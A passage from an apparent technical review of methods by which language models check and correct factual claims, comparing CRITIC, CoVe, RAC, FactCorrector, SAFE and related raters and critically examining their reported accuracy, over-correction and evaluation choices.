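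Leaving consistent answers alone saves searches and protects some correct answers, but a model can be consistently wrong. *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested this rule on questions about facts that had changed from what the model had learned. The rule triggered an edit in only 37% of cases, because the model confidently kept giving the outdated answer.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) tests more directly what search adds by running the same procedure with and without it. The model drafts an answer and is prompted to say what is wrong with it. It then writes Google queries, reads up to 400 characters from the top page, and writes a critique and a new answer. It repeats this for up to three rounds. In the version without search, the model makes up the evidence itself.

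The table gives the percentage of ChatGPT's answers that exactly matched a reference answer, on samples of 500 questions from each dataset.

| Questions | Draft | Revised without search | Revised with search | Revised with search, wrong drafts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 | 69.6 |
| TriviaQA | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 80.9 |
| HotpotQA | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 | 44.3 |

Self-checking helped a little, and search helped more on all three datasets. An older model, text-davinci-003, lost 2.2 points on AmbigNQ when it checked its answers without search and gained 5.8 points when it used search.

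For the last column, the researchers used the reference answers to revise only the wrong drafts, which a deployed system couldn't do. The gap between the last two columns therefore shows how much revision damaged right answers. On AmbigNQ, the figures imply that CRITIC corrected 89 of 241 wrong answers and spoiled 38 of 259 right ones. Exact matching counts some harmless rewording as an error, so the true damage may be smaller. Search more than doubled the gain from self-checking, but a substantial number of over-corrections remained.

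*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2026) proposes CoVe-RAG+, a version of CoVe with retrieval, for engineering work. The model drafts an answer from retrieved documents, then uses the same documents to answer a question about each claim in the draft. If its confidence in an answer is low, the program retrieves more documents and tries again. It marks claims it still can't verify for the user to review. The reported results can't show whether this helps, because all nine scores in the main comparison also appear in Dhuliawala and colleagues' results, where they belong to other systems and tasks.

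*SoK* (2026), a survey of systems in which models direct their own searches, warns that checking a draft against retrieved evidence roughly doubles the response time and can attach irrelevant sources to claims.

### Self-checking compared with outside evidence

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found no consensus among researchers on how much self-checking can achieve. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, then built a benchmark that compares methods with and without outside help on short-answer questions, mathematics and programming.

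Reflexion, in which a model reviews a failed attempt and tries again, showed the largest difference between results with and without tools. Averaged over several models, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 80.8% to 69.5% without tools and rose to 88.0% with them. This probably exaggerates the value of tools, because Reflexion was designed to use them. CoVe, which was designed to work without tools, gained 2.3 points on HotpotQA, compared with 4.7 for RARR. CoVe gained more than RARR on two of the three mathematics sets, which is unsurprising because web searches are of little help there.

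Tie and colleagues also counted corrections and new errors separately, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three of the harder sets. CoVe corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and made 7.5% of right ones wrong. For RARR, the rates were 47.1% and 4.5%. Tie and colleagues describe the rates of new errors as low, but whether they are low enough depends on the draft.

On HotpotQA, about 88% of Claude's first answers were right. At that accuracy, the correction and error rates for this set imply that CoVe would correct about 6 wrong answers in every 100 answers and make about 6 right ones wrong. RARR would also correct about 6 but make only 4 right ones wrong. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions where only 32% of the first answers were right, CoVe would correct about 21 and make 3 right ones wrong. The benchmark used short answers, so these rates may not apply to long factual texts.

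Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, ran a similar comparison on the newer models Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. One task was to give the molecular formulas of compounds. Without correction, 21.7% of the formulas were wrong, and CoVe without tools lowered this only to 18.8%. The team's own system looked up each formula in PubChem, a chemical database, and gave the model the recorded formula when the two disagreed. This cut the error rate to about 4%, correcting 86 wrong answers and making 6 correct ones wrong. PubChem also supplied the answer key, so the result applies to a system that has access to the right source.

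The models' errors were concentrated among rare and recent compounds, which helps explain why CoVe did so little here. CoVe can help a model use a fact it already knows, such as a birthplace, but it can't supply the formula of a new drug that the model never learned. Most of the gain from the database went to the weaker models. Qwen's error rate fell from 46% to 1%, while GPT-5.5's was already 1% without it.

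Polat and colleagues express the effect of correction as a formula:

$$e_1 = e_0(1 - r_d r_p) + (1 - e_0)\phi\rho$$

Here *e*₀ and *e*₁ are the shares of answers that are wrong before and after correction. Recall, *r*<sub>d</sub>, is the share of wrong answers that the verifier flags, and repair success, *r*<sub>p</sub>, is the share of those that the model then corrects. The false-alarm rate, φ, is the share of right answers that the verifier flags, and ρ is the share of those that revision makes wrong. The first term is the share of answers that stay wrong, and the second is the share that become wrong. For molecular formulas, *e*₀ was 0.22, recall was 0.82 and repair success was 0.97. If false alarms do negligible damage, the formula predicts a final error rate of 4.5%, close to the observed 4%.

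Repair worked at least 80% of the time on every type of claim analysed, but detection rates varied widely. For formation energies, which measure the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, the verifier detected only 19% of the errors. The error rate fell from 31% to 24%, with 45 wrong answers corrected and 18 correct answers made wrong. CoVe barely changed the error rate. A simpler prompt that asked the models to criticise and revise their own answers corrected 35 and made 55 wrong.

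Outside evidence can also cause false alarms when it describes a slightly different quantity. Polat and colleagues' verifier initially flagged 116 answers about band gaps, a property that affects how a material conducts electricity. Of these, 107 were correct but were flagged because the models had given experimental values, while the database held calculated values, which run lower.

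## RAC and FactCorrector: correcting long answers claim by claim

RARR edits a passage one question at a time, so a long answer needs many searches and rounds of editing. Two later systems, Retrieval Augmented Correction (RAC) and FactCorrector, check the claims separately and then rewrite the whole answer at once. RAC uses a single search, while FactCorrector can make hundreds of comparisons to weigh conflicting passages.

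### How RAC corrects an answer

*RAC* (Li and Flanigan, 2025) uses the original request as the search query and checks every claim against the same retrieved text. The language model splits the answer into claims, corrects each one using that text, and rewrites the answer to match the corrected claims. In one example, a draft biography of the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan gave his birth date as 12 March 1976 and his debut year as 2003. RAC changed these to 20 March 1977 and 2002.

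This basic version has no verifier, so the reviser receives every claim, with an instruction to repeat correct ones unchanged. Li and Flanigan add a verifier when the model has read the retrieved text before drafting, as in retrieval-augmented generation. The verifier labels each claim true, false or not mentioned, and the reviser corrects only the false ones.

The table shows why they use two versions. It gives the FActScore of biographies written by Llama 2 7B, which also checked and corrected them.

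| How the model wrote the draft | Draft | After correcting every claim | After correcting flagged claims only |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 48.7 | 79.8 | 50.4 |
| With the retrieved text | 90.2 | 81.4 | 90.7 |

When the drafts were poor, adding the verifier removed almost all of the gain, so it must have missed most of the errors. Sending every claim to the reviser lowered the score by almost nine points when the drafts were good, which Li and Flanigan attribute to errors the model introduces when it revises claims that were already right. A weak verifier can still be useful if most claims are true, because it keeps the reviser from changing them.

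The rewriting step can also produce odd text. In a biography of the actress Sara Paxton, Llama 2 invented a brother, an album and several roles. The corrected biography denies each of these, saying for example that she did not release the album, although a reader who never saw the draft would have no reason to think she had. In another version, the verifier correctly flagged her birth date, which the draft gave as 25 November 1988 instead of 25 April. The reviser deleted the date and kept the birthplace, and a precision score doesn't penalise that omission.

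### What the 30% improvement measures

Li and Flanigan report improvements of "up to 30%", meaning percentage points of FActScore on biographies that three small open models wrote without retrieval.

| Model | Draft from memory | After RAC | Draft with retrieved text | After RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.7 | 79.8 | 90.2 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.1 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8 | 80.0 | 90.3 | 91.2 |
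| GPT-3.5 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 93.4 | 93.7 |
| GPT-4o | 90.6 | 94.7 | 92.7 | 92.9 |

For every model except GPT-4o, giving the model the retrieved text before it wrote worked better than correcting its draft afterwards. Applying RAC to answers written with that text added at most 1.3 points. Some of the gains also depended on having a stronger model make the corrections. Llama 3 scored 82.6 when GPT-3.5 revised its answers and 76.7 when it corrected them itself.

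The biography test is also unusually easy for a system with a search engine. FActScore checks claims against the person's Wikipedia article. RAC searched for each person's name plus the word "Wikipedia" and used the first suitable Wikipedia article. When Li and Flanigan gave GPT-3.5 the exact text that FActScore uses, its corrected drafts scored 88.4 instead of 88.2, so the search must usually have found the same article. The 30-point gain mostly shows that a model can copy facts from the article used to score it.

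Results on the other two datasets are harder to interpret. On 100 questions from LongFact, which asks for long, detailed answers, RAC raised GPT-4o's score from 71.9 to 73.6 without retrieved text and from 82.9 to 83.0 with it. Both gains are far smaller than the margins of error. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and the researchers scored each answer by whether its wording was closer to correct or incorrect reference answers. On one of these measures, Llama 2 rose from 49.9 to 84.5, while GPT-4o reached only 60.3. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, is unlikely to be that much more truthful than GPT-4o, so answers phrased in a particular way probably score higher on this measure.

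One of the researchers also examined 100 of GPT-4o's corrected TruthfulQA answers by hand. Every stage had worked in 90 of them. Of the other ten, four failed because of poor search results and one because of a newly introduced error.

RAC's clearest advantage is speed. Li and Flanigan measured how long each system took to produce a corrected biography, relative to writing one from retrieved text without correcting it. RAC took 3.9 times as long, CRITIC 10 times and RARR 70 times. EVER, which checks and corrects each sentence as the model writes, took 150 times as long. The advertised 40-fold speedup is therefore over EVER, and the speedup over RARR is about 18-fold. EVER was more accurate on some of the biographies, scoring 93.3 on GPT-3.5's drafts from memory, compared with RAC's 88.2. RARR barely improved those drafts, and on the better drafts that GPT-3.5 wrote with retrieved text, it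 lowered the score from 93.4 to 85.5.

### FactCorrector: weighing passages that disagree

RAC asks a language model for one verdict on each claim and has no separate step for handling conflicting sources. FactCorrector, from a team at IBM, estimates how likely each claim is to be true given all the retrieved passages. Its verifier is *FactReasoner*, a slightly older system that Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested separately.

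The verifier retrieves passages for each claim and compares every claim with every passage, including those retrieved for other claims. For each pair, a language model classifies the passage as entailing the claim, contradicting it or having no bearing on it, and rates its confidence in that relation. The verifier can also compare passages with each other, treating two as equivalent if each entails the other. It then combines all these relations into a probability for each claim.

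One of the examples in FactCorrector's prompt is the claim that the Pacific Ocean covers exactly 155 million square kilometres. One passage reports that older geographical records give this figure, and another that updated measurements suggest about 168 million. Suppose the model is 80% confident that the first passage entails the claim and 90% confident that the second contradicts it. The claim starts at 50%, and if both passages are reliable, its probability is:

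$$P(\text{claim}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31$$

The top line is the weight for the claim being true, and the bottom line adds the weight for it being false. FactReasoner also assigns each passage a 1% chance of being wrong, which raises the result to 0.32. Marinescu and colleagues use the same confidence levels in their own example, then add a third passage that contradicts the second but doesn't mention the claim. This weakens the second passage's influence and raises the claim's probability to 0.59.

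However, the calculation treats passages as independent evidence even if one copies another. If a second website repeated the old figure in different words, and the model was again 80% confident, the probability would rise from 0.32 to 0.64. The verifier would then accept the claim because of a copy that adds no new information. FactReasoner removes exact duplicates, but this wouldn't remove a reworded copy.

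*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) turns these probabilities into feedback. A claim above 0.5 counts as true, one below 0.5 as false, and one at exactly 0.5 as unverified, usually because no passage is relevant to it. The reviser receives the original answer, the false and unverified claims, and the passages linked to each false claim, marked as supporting or contradicting it, and writes one coherent new answer. The program scores this answer with the same verifier and keeps it only if its factual precision has risen. It repeats the process until the answer reaches a target score or stops improving.

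This takes far more computation than RAC. An answer with 20 claims and three different passages for each would need 1,200 comparisons between claims and passages in every round.

### Deleting unverified claims and ignoring the model's own knowledge

FactCorrector prompts its reviser to remove any claim that the passages can neither prove nor disprove. Like FAVA's deletions, this removes invented details that no source contradicts, but it also removes true claims when the search finds nothing about them.

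Using Llama 3.1 70B and passages from Wikipedia, Marinescu and colleagues tested the verifier on ChatGPT biographies that people had already labelled. On average, it accepted 19 claims per biography, found 2 contradicted and left 9 undecided. These results suggest that, under this rule, FactCorrector would delete several claims for every one it tried to correct. The verifier's average accuracy implies that the annotators had marked about 4 of the 11 contradicted or undecided claims as supported.

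The number of deletions also depends on where the system searches. On identical long answers to history questions from a Reddit forum, the same verifier left 10 claims per answer undecided when it used Wikipedia but only 3 when it used Google. Deleting undecided claims would therefore have removed about seven more per answer with Wikipedia because it is a narrower source. In early experiments with RAC, Li and Flanigan tried deleting claims that the evidence didn't mention, got worse results, and decided to keep them.

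Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also forbid the reviser to use its own knowledge. It must rely on the passages and report where they disagree, even if the new answer then contradicts itself. This should stop a model from replacing one false claim from memory with another, and makes each change easier to trace to a source. It also prevents the reviser from using that knowledge to reject a bad passage. If the draft is right and a misleading page contradicts it, the reviser is supposed to include both versions.

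A sample revision of the Pacific Ocean claim, written for another prompt in the paper, shows how a correction can remove accurate information. The revision reasonably handles the conflict by giving both 155 and 168 million square kilometres and explaining that estimates vary. But it omits the original sentence's true statement that the Pacific is the largest ocean on Earth, which nobody had flagged.

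The paper does not test FactCorrector without these two rules. The nearest comparison is a simple prompt to rewrite the answer from memory. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this lowered the precision of biographies from 0.56 to 0.33, which supports the ban on using the model's own knowledge. But with three other models, rewriting from memory did nearly as well as FactCorrector on a set of everyday questions.

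### FactCorrector's results

Those everyday questions come from VELI5, a dataset of 17,522 answers that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues built for the project. Half of the answers are the most upvoted replies from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For the other half, the team told the model Mixtral to write something false. Some of the resulting errors are easy to spot, such as the claim that Satoshi Nakamoto, the creator of Bitcoin, stayed anonymous by using his real name. The corrections labeled "ground truth" in the dataset are FactCorrector's own output.

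The table shows factual precision on 200 of these answers before and after correction. In each row, one model both ran FactCorrector and scored the results.

| Model | Draft | RAC | Rewritten from memory | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Granite 4.0 small | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

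FactCorrector raised precision by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.16 for RAC and 0.17 for rewriting from memory. Most of the corrected answers got longer, so shorter answers don't explain the gain. With Mixtral, the average number of claims rose from 8 to 15.

FactCorrector's lead over RAC was less consistent on other datasets. On 183 biographies, it improved precision more than RAC with three of the four models, but none of the differences was statistically significant. On 200 answers to history questions, which were already mostly accurate, FactCorrector changed average precision by between −0.02 and +0.03. Only 25 of the 48 significance tests reached the usual 5% level, including 4 of the 12 comparisons with RAC, though Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe the tests as strong evidence that FactCorrector beats every rival across all datasets and models.

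### Scoring a corrector with its own verifier

The main problem with these scores is that FactCorrector's own verifier produced them, using the same method, language model and search engine as the corrector. FactCorrector also discards any rewrite that the verifier doesn't score higher, so it selects directly for the reported measure.

This can mislead. Suppose an answer has eight true claims and two false ones, and the verifier catches one false claim, misses the other and wrongly flags a true claim because of a misleading page. The verifier accepts the other eight claims, so the answer scores 0.8. The reviser then corrects the false claim that was caught and changes the true claim to match the misleading page. If the scorer finds the same page, it accepts all ten claims and the score rises to 1.0, even though the answer still has eight true claims and two false ones.

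FactCorrector's gains are probably at least partly real, since many errors in VELI5 are obvious and any competent reviser would fix them. But the scores depend heavily on which model does the scoring. The draft answers were the same in every row of the table, yet their precision ranged from 0.62 to 0.78. That gap of 0.16 is as large as RAC's average improvement. Scoring each correction with the other three models would have been a useful check, although the models would still have shared a method and a search engine.

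Search researchers have measured the same problem. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) examines systems that rank results using the same language-model evaluator that later grades them. Human and automatic evaluators disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned a system to its automatic judge. The system achieved near-perfect scores when parts of the evaluation, such as the judge's prompt or the list of facts it checked for, were leaked to it or were predictable. FactCorrector has this kind of knowledge about its evaluation by design.

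However, using the same model as writer and judge doesn't always inflate scores. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) compares different judges on the same answers, and traces their apparent leniency towards their own model's answers to a mismatch between the labels and the judges' task. The greater concern for FactCorrector is that the reviser sees the verifier's objections and rewrites the answer until none remain.

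RAC has a milder version of the problem. FActScore checked claims differently from RAC, but both relied on the same Wikipedia articles, so a claim that repeated an error in an article would pass both checks.

Two other tests of FactCorrector are more informative because its verifier didn't score the results. In the first, people examined 30 corrected VELI5 answers claim by claim. They judged that FactCorrector had properly corrected 67% of the wrong claims, but had failed to preserve 28% of the correct ones and had only partly preserved another 9%. An average answer had 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones, so FactCorrector fixed about 1.6 errors per answer and lost about 1.2 true claims. Some of the lost claims may have been unimportant, and omitting a true claim is usually less harmful than stating a false one. Still, FactCorrector looks much less useful by this count than by its rise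 in precision.

The annotators seem to have worked from labels that already marked each claim as correct or incorrect. If those labels came from the verifier, the study couldn't measure how often the verifier flagged true claims by mistake. Nobody rated RAC's corrections in the same way, so the study can't show which system is better.

The second test measures over-correction more directly. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave each system 100 true claims, each with one passage that supported it and one that contradicted it. The right response was to leave the claim alone. DeepSeek-V3.2, which was not used to make the corrections, judged whether each result kept the claim's original meaning. The table shows how many of the 100 claims did.

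| Model | RAC | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 87 | 87 |
| Granite 4.0 small | 73 | 78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77 | 60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89 | 66 |

FactCorrector had its highest precision on VELI5 with Llama, but with that model it changed the meaning of 40 out of 100 true claims. The test supplied a false passage for every true claim, which real searches would do less often, so this result doesn't estimate the damage in ordinary use. Some of the changed claims may also have presented both versions, as the prompt requires. Presenting both still weakens a true statement, and RAC changed true claims much less often with two of the four models.

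### Correcting with several search methods, or during reasoning

Two related systems were less exposed to this problem because their developers compared the output with reference answers. The first, Mask-to-Correct+, deals with conflicting evidence by making several corrections and choosing between them. It masks different parts of a claim that might be wrong, and a language model fills the gaps using passages from one search method. It then picks the candidate correction that best combines support from the passages with similarity to the original claim. It repeats this with three other search methods and takes a majority vote.

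The vote helped very little on general claims from Wikipedia, where Santra and colleagues report a SARI score of 50.7 for the vote and 50.4 for the best single search method, using Qwen 2.5. On scientific claims, the vote did worse than the best single method, scoring 38.5 against 41.7, probably because several weaker searches outvoted the good one. In one failure, a claim gave the number of Mormons in 2017 as 417. One candidate had the right figure, 15,882,417, but the final answer was 64,123.

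CheckRLM corrects facts while a model is still reasoning. After each paragraph, a second model extracts the claims that matter to the question, searches for documents about them and changes only the words that the documents show to be wrong. The first model then continues from the corrected paragraph. The timing matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. In one example, the model named the wrong film director and then gave that man's birth date. When a check ran after the reasoning had finished, it corrected the name but left the wrong date.

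*CheckRLM* reports an average score of 45.4 across five sets of questions with the reasoning model QwQ-32B, compared with 41.5 for Search-o1, which lets the model search as it reasons but has no separate correction step. CheckRLM also used less time and fewer tokens than Search-o1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, possibly because correcting an error early kept the model from building on it.

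## SAFE: rating long answers with web search

FactCorrector's verifier both guided its revisions and scored them, so nobody could tell from the score how many true claims the revisions had damaged. A separate, tested rater would give better evidence. One widely used rater is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024 with the LongFact prompts. SAFE rates answers without editing them, but developers have since used similar raters to guide revision and train models.

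### How SAFE rates an answer

SAFE combines a language model with Google Search. The model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it can stand alone. Searching the web gives SAFE more evidence than FActScore, which uses a single Wikipedia article. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which claims that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's Wikipedia article doesn't name the film's director, so FActScore would mark the claim as unsupported, but a web search can find the article about the film.

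The model then drops claims that have nothing to do with the prompt, so that an answer doesn't gain credit for padding. Researchers disagree about whether this step helps. Zhao and colleagues saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they examined, and they cite earlier work in which the filter removed relevant claims. But Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of long answers. They also had people check their own relevance filter, which was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

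For each remaining claim, the model writes a search query, reads the snippets from the top three results, and uses what it has found to write the next query. By default it searches five times. If the first search on the end of the Second Punic War returns only snippets about Hannibal's march, the model could search for the peace treaty next. It then judges whether the collected snippets support the claim.

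Zhao and colleagues found that checking one biography this way took almost 29 minutes and cost $0.49 when the steps ran one after another. *EAVer* (2026) attributes part of the cost to raters that search separately for related claims. Its system groups related claims, searches only when the model is uncertain, and stores the evidence for reuse.

### A score that also rewards detail

A model can raise its factual precision by writing less. SAFE's score, F1@K, counters this by setting a target number of supported claims, *K*. If an answer has *T* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, the score combines precision *P* with a form of recall, *R*<sub>K</sub>:

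$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

Recall here measures how close an answer comes to the target number of supported claims, and an answer with no supported claims scores zero. The table applies the formula, with *K* set to 8, to the earlier answer about the Second Punic War, which made five claims and got one date wrong.

| Version of the answer | Supported | Total | Precision | Recall | F1@8 |
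|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 4 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Wrong date deleted | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Wrong date corrected | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Everything deleted except one true claim | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Precision is the same for the last three versions, but F1@8 ranks the corrected answer first and the gutted one last. F1@8 is therefore a better measure than precision for revised answers, at least until an answer reaches the target of *K* supported claims. Above *K*, a reviser can delete true claims without lowering recall.

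The choice of *K* can affect F1@*K* more than differences in accuracy do. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) scored several models with *K* set to 100, using prompts that asked for as much detail as possible. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a precision of 89% and made 52 claims per answer, while GPT-4 Turbo had a precision of 88% and made 109. Their F1@100 scores were 62 and 92, respectively. Some researchers instead set *K* to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing. Amatya and colleagues found that adding or removing models from the comparison could then move the score of an unchanged answer by more than 0.1.

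Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *VERIFACT* that a fixed target can also overstate coverage for simple questions and understate it for complex ones. They instead compiled a list of relevant facts for each prompt and counted how many an answer included. When asked why English wasn't the official language of the United States, Llama 3.1 70B correctly replied that the country had no official language at the federal level but gave no reasons. Every claim was supported, but the answer covered only 34% of the listed facts.

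Rewarding detail has a drawback, because models make proportionally more mistakes when they write more. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, and precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Early mistakes probably didn't cause the drop by leading to later ones, since planting an error in the first sentence barely changed the accuracy of the rest. Precision was 2 to 3 points higher when the model divided 400 words between two topics than when it wrote them all about one. The researchers conclude that a model uses its most reliable facts first and then moves on to less reliable details. A high target for *K* pushes it towards those details.

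### The comparison with crowd workers

DeepMind tested SAFE against crowd workers on about 16,000 facts. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, the two gave the same verdict 72% of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. SAFE cost about a twentieth as much as the workers. The paper described raters like SAFE as capable of "superhuman" performance.

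Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry's claims, objected that this might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. Song's *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation* gives the objection some support. Experts in that research judged factuality more accurately than crowd workers, who tended to favour superficial qualities such as conciseness.

The figures suggest that SAFE was more accurate than these workers. At the same rates, the two would disagree on 28 of every 100 facts, and SAFE would be right on about 21 of those and the workers on at most 7. SAFE would therefore lead by about 14 points, since the two would give the same rating on each of the other 72 facts.

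But its accuracy depends mostly on those 72 shared verdicts. SAFE was 93% accurate if all of them were right, but only 79% accurate if a fifth were wrong. A sample of disagreements can't show which is closer to the truth, because it leaves out every fact on which SAFE and the workers made the same mistake. Shared mistakes are likely when both rely on the same misleading page, or when the claim they are checking has lost part of its meaning.

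### Claims that lose their conditions

Claims often lose part of their meaning when SAFE splits an answer. Liu and colleagues had four annotators examine 451 claims that SAFE's method extracted from answers by GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The annotators found 12.68% incomplete. About half of these had lost a condition, and more than a third referred ambiguously to a person or thing.

One answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE's version dropped the condition, which turned a hypothetical statement into a general prediction, and a search could support one of these claims but not the other.

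The method also left out an average of 1.24 facts per answer, compared with about 24.5 that it extracted. The omitted facts were mostly links between statements, such as a claim that one event caused another. If that claim is wrong but both events are real, the rater will find no error when it checks only the events.

To see how much incomplete claims matter, Liu and colleagues had people restore the missing context and then checked the claims again. The verdict changed for 24.9% of them, usually from supported to not supported. In the first sample, 12.68% of claims were incomplete, so if the same rate applied there, about 3% of all verdicts would change. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers chose answers with many incomplete claims for the second test.

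Their own system, VeriFact, adds a repair step before the search. Three language models look for incomplete claims and missing links, and VeriFact sends a claim for repair if any of them flags it. Individual models agreed poorly with the annotators, but together they found 89% of the incomplete claims. Unnecessary flags matter less here than in a reviser, because rewording a complete claim usually leaves it correct. On the difficult answers, the share of incomplete claims fell from 56.7% with SAFE to 22.5% with VeriFact. However, GPT-4o counted the incomplete claims and was also one of the three models that had flagged claims for repair.

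### Snippets that mislead the rater

Zhao and colleagues tested SAFE's verdicts more directly. Three trained students with full internet access labelled 786 claims from 18 model-written biographies, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. SAFE agreed with it on 84.48% of the claims and FActScore on 69.97%. The researchers' own rater, BAFE, reached 89.31% at about a seventh of SAFE's cost.

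BAFE first checks each claim against a Wikipedia page. It rewrites the claim to stand alone and runs a single Google search only if the page doesn't support the claim. Its advantage over SAFE is 38 of the 786 claims. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 786 claims came from only 18 answers on one type of task.

SAFE wrongly marked as unsupported the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. His Wikipedia article describes a stage career that began in 1964, but the search snippets mostly listed his films and television shows. Several snippets ended with a note from Google that the words "career" and "plays" were missing from the page.

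More searches don't necessarily correct such mistakes. Another claim was that the film *City of God* had received four Academy Award nominations, which is true. SAFE's searches kept returning a snippet that began "75 wins & 50 nominations. Academy Awards, USA." The 50 nominations covered all awards, but SAFE treated them as Academy Award nominations and rejected the claim. BAFE's single search used the top five results and included the page titles, and one result gave the correct number. A reviser acting on SAFE's verdict and evidence could have changed the correct four nominations to 50.

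BAFE checks rejected claims a second time but accepts the others after one check. This should reduce false alarms, as in the Gasalla case, but it can't catch a false claim that the first check accepted. The overall agreement figure doesn't separate these two kinds of error.

In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported statements that a rater accepts and the share of unsupported ones that it rejects. A rater that accepts everything scores 50%, however few errors the text contains. SAFE, run with GPT-4o mini, averaged 53.5%, barely better than chance. VeriScore, another rater that searches the web, reached 64.5% with the same model.

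Ordinary accuracy can be fairly high even when balanced accuracy is low. A simplified version of ElementCheck, the team's own rater, rated 79% of sentences correctly. It accepted 95% of the supported sentences but rejected only 16% of the unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 55%. A reviser that relied on it would leave most errors in place.

The result probably understates SAFE's performance. Wang and colleagues scored whole sentences, so they had to match SAFE's claims back to the sentences they came from and combine the verdicts. SAFE also gave verdicts on 96% of the sentences, while VeriScore gave verdicts on 74% and may have skipped some of the harder ones. The rerun averaged 94 claims and 94 searches per answer, which suggests that SAFE ran one search per claim instead of the usual five.

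The ElementCheck experiments also suggest that another search can help when it targets the part of a sentence that is still unsettled. Doubling the number of search results from 10 to 20 slightly lowered the stripped-down version's balanced accuracy. But when the system wrote a new claim about the unsettled part and searched for that, the share of unsupported sentences it rejected rose from 16% to 52%. SAFE's repeated searches for *City of God* failed because they kept returning the same page.

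### Search tools for AI annotators

Developers also use language models to choose the better of two answers, to compare models and to produce training data. These annotators may favor the better-written answer and miss a wrong date. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave them a fact-checking tool based on SAFE. The tool splits both answers into claims and searches for evidence on each, and the model sees the results before choosing an answer. The team left out SAFE's relevance check, reasoning that any false statement could matter in the comparison.

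For the test, GPT-4o mini wrote pairs of answers to 100 LongFact prompts. The researchers planted one to three factual errors in one answer of each pair and used the other as the reference choice. Random guessing would pick the reference choice half the time.

| Annotator | Agreement without the tool | Agreement with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
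| Non-expert humans, ties excluded | 77% | – |

The simple prompt only asked which answer was better. The detailed one gave longer instructions and asked the model to write its own answer first. Changing the prompt raised agreement by 15 points without any search, while adding the tool to the detailed prompt raised it by only 2 more. If the researchers had tested the tool with only the simple prompt, it would have appeared to add 18 points. The steps around the search also mattered, since simply giving GPT-4o access to web search and a code interpreter didn't noticeably improve its performance.

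The tool-using annotators agreed with the reference choices 3 to 4 percentage points more often than the humans did, a difference of three or four pairs out of 100. The humans called 18% of the pairs ties, which the 77% figure excludes. The reference choice depends on where the researchers planted errors. They corrected obvious mistakes in the other answer but may have missed others.

Choosing an answer is also easier than judging every claim in it. An annotator that detects one planted error can choose correctly even if it misjudges several other claims, but a reviser relying on the same judgments would act on each mistake.

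### Using a rater as feedback

FactCorrector's verifier gave feedback on a finished answer. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) uses VeriScore to give similar feedback while the model is still writing. Such a system could learn only to satisfy VeriScore, so the researchers compared VeriScore's verdicts with human judgements. Agreement was no lower for text written with the feedback than for text written without it. This is encouraging, but the comparison used only 120 judgements, and the annotators couldn't decide on 25.

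A rater's verdicts can also change the model itself. In FactAlign, the training method from Huang and Chen's paper, a model writes answers to factual prompts and a rater modelled on SAFE checks them. To save money, this rater uses GPT-3.5 Turbo and searches a copy of Wikipedia instead of the web. The ratings become labels at two levels:

- **Whole answers:** an answer is good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and bad otherwise.
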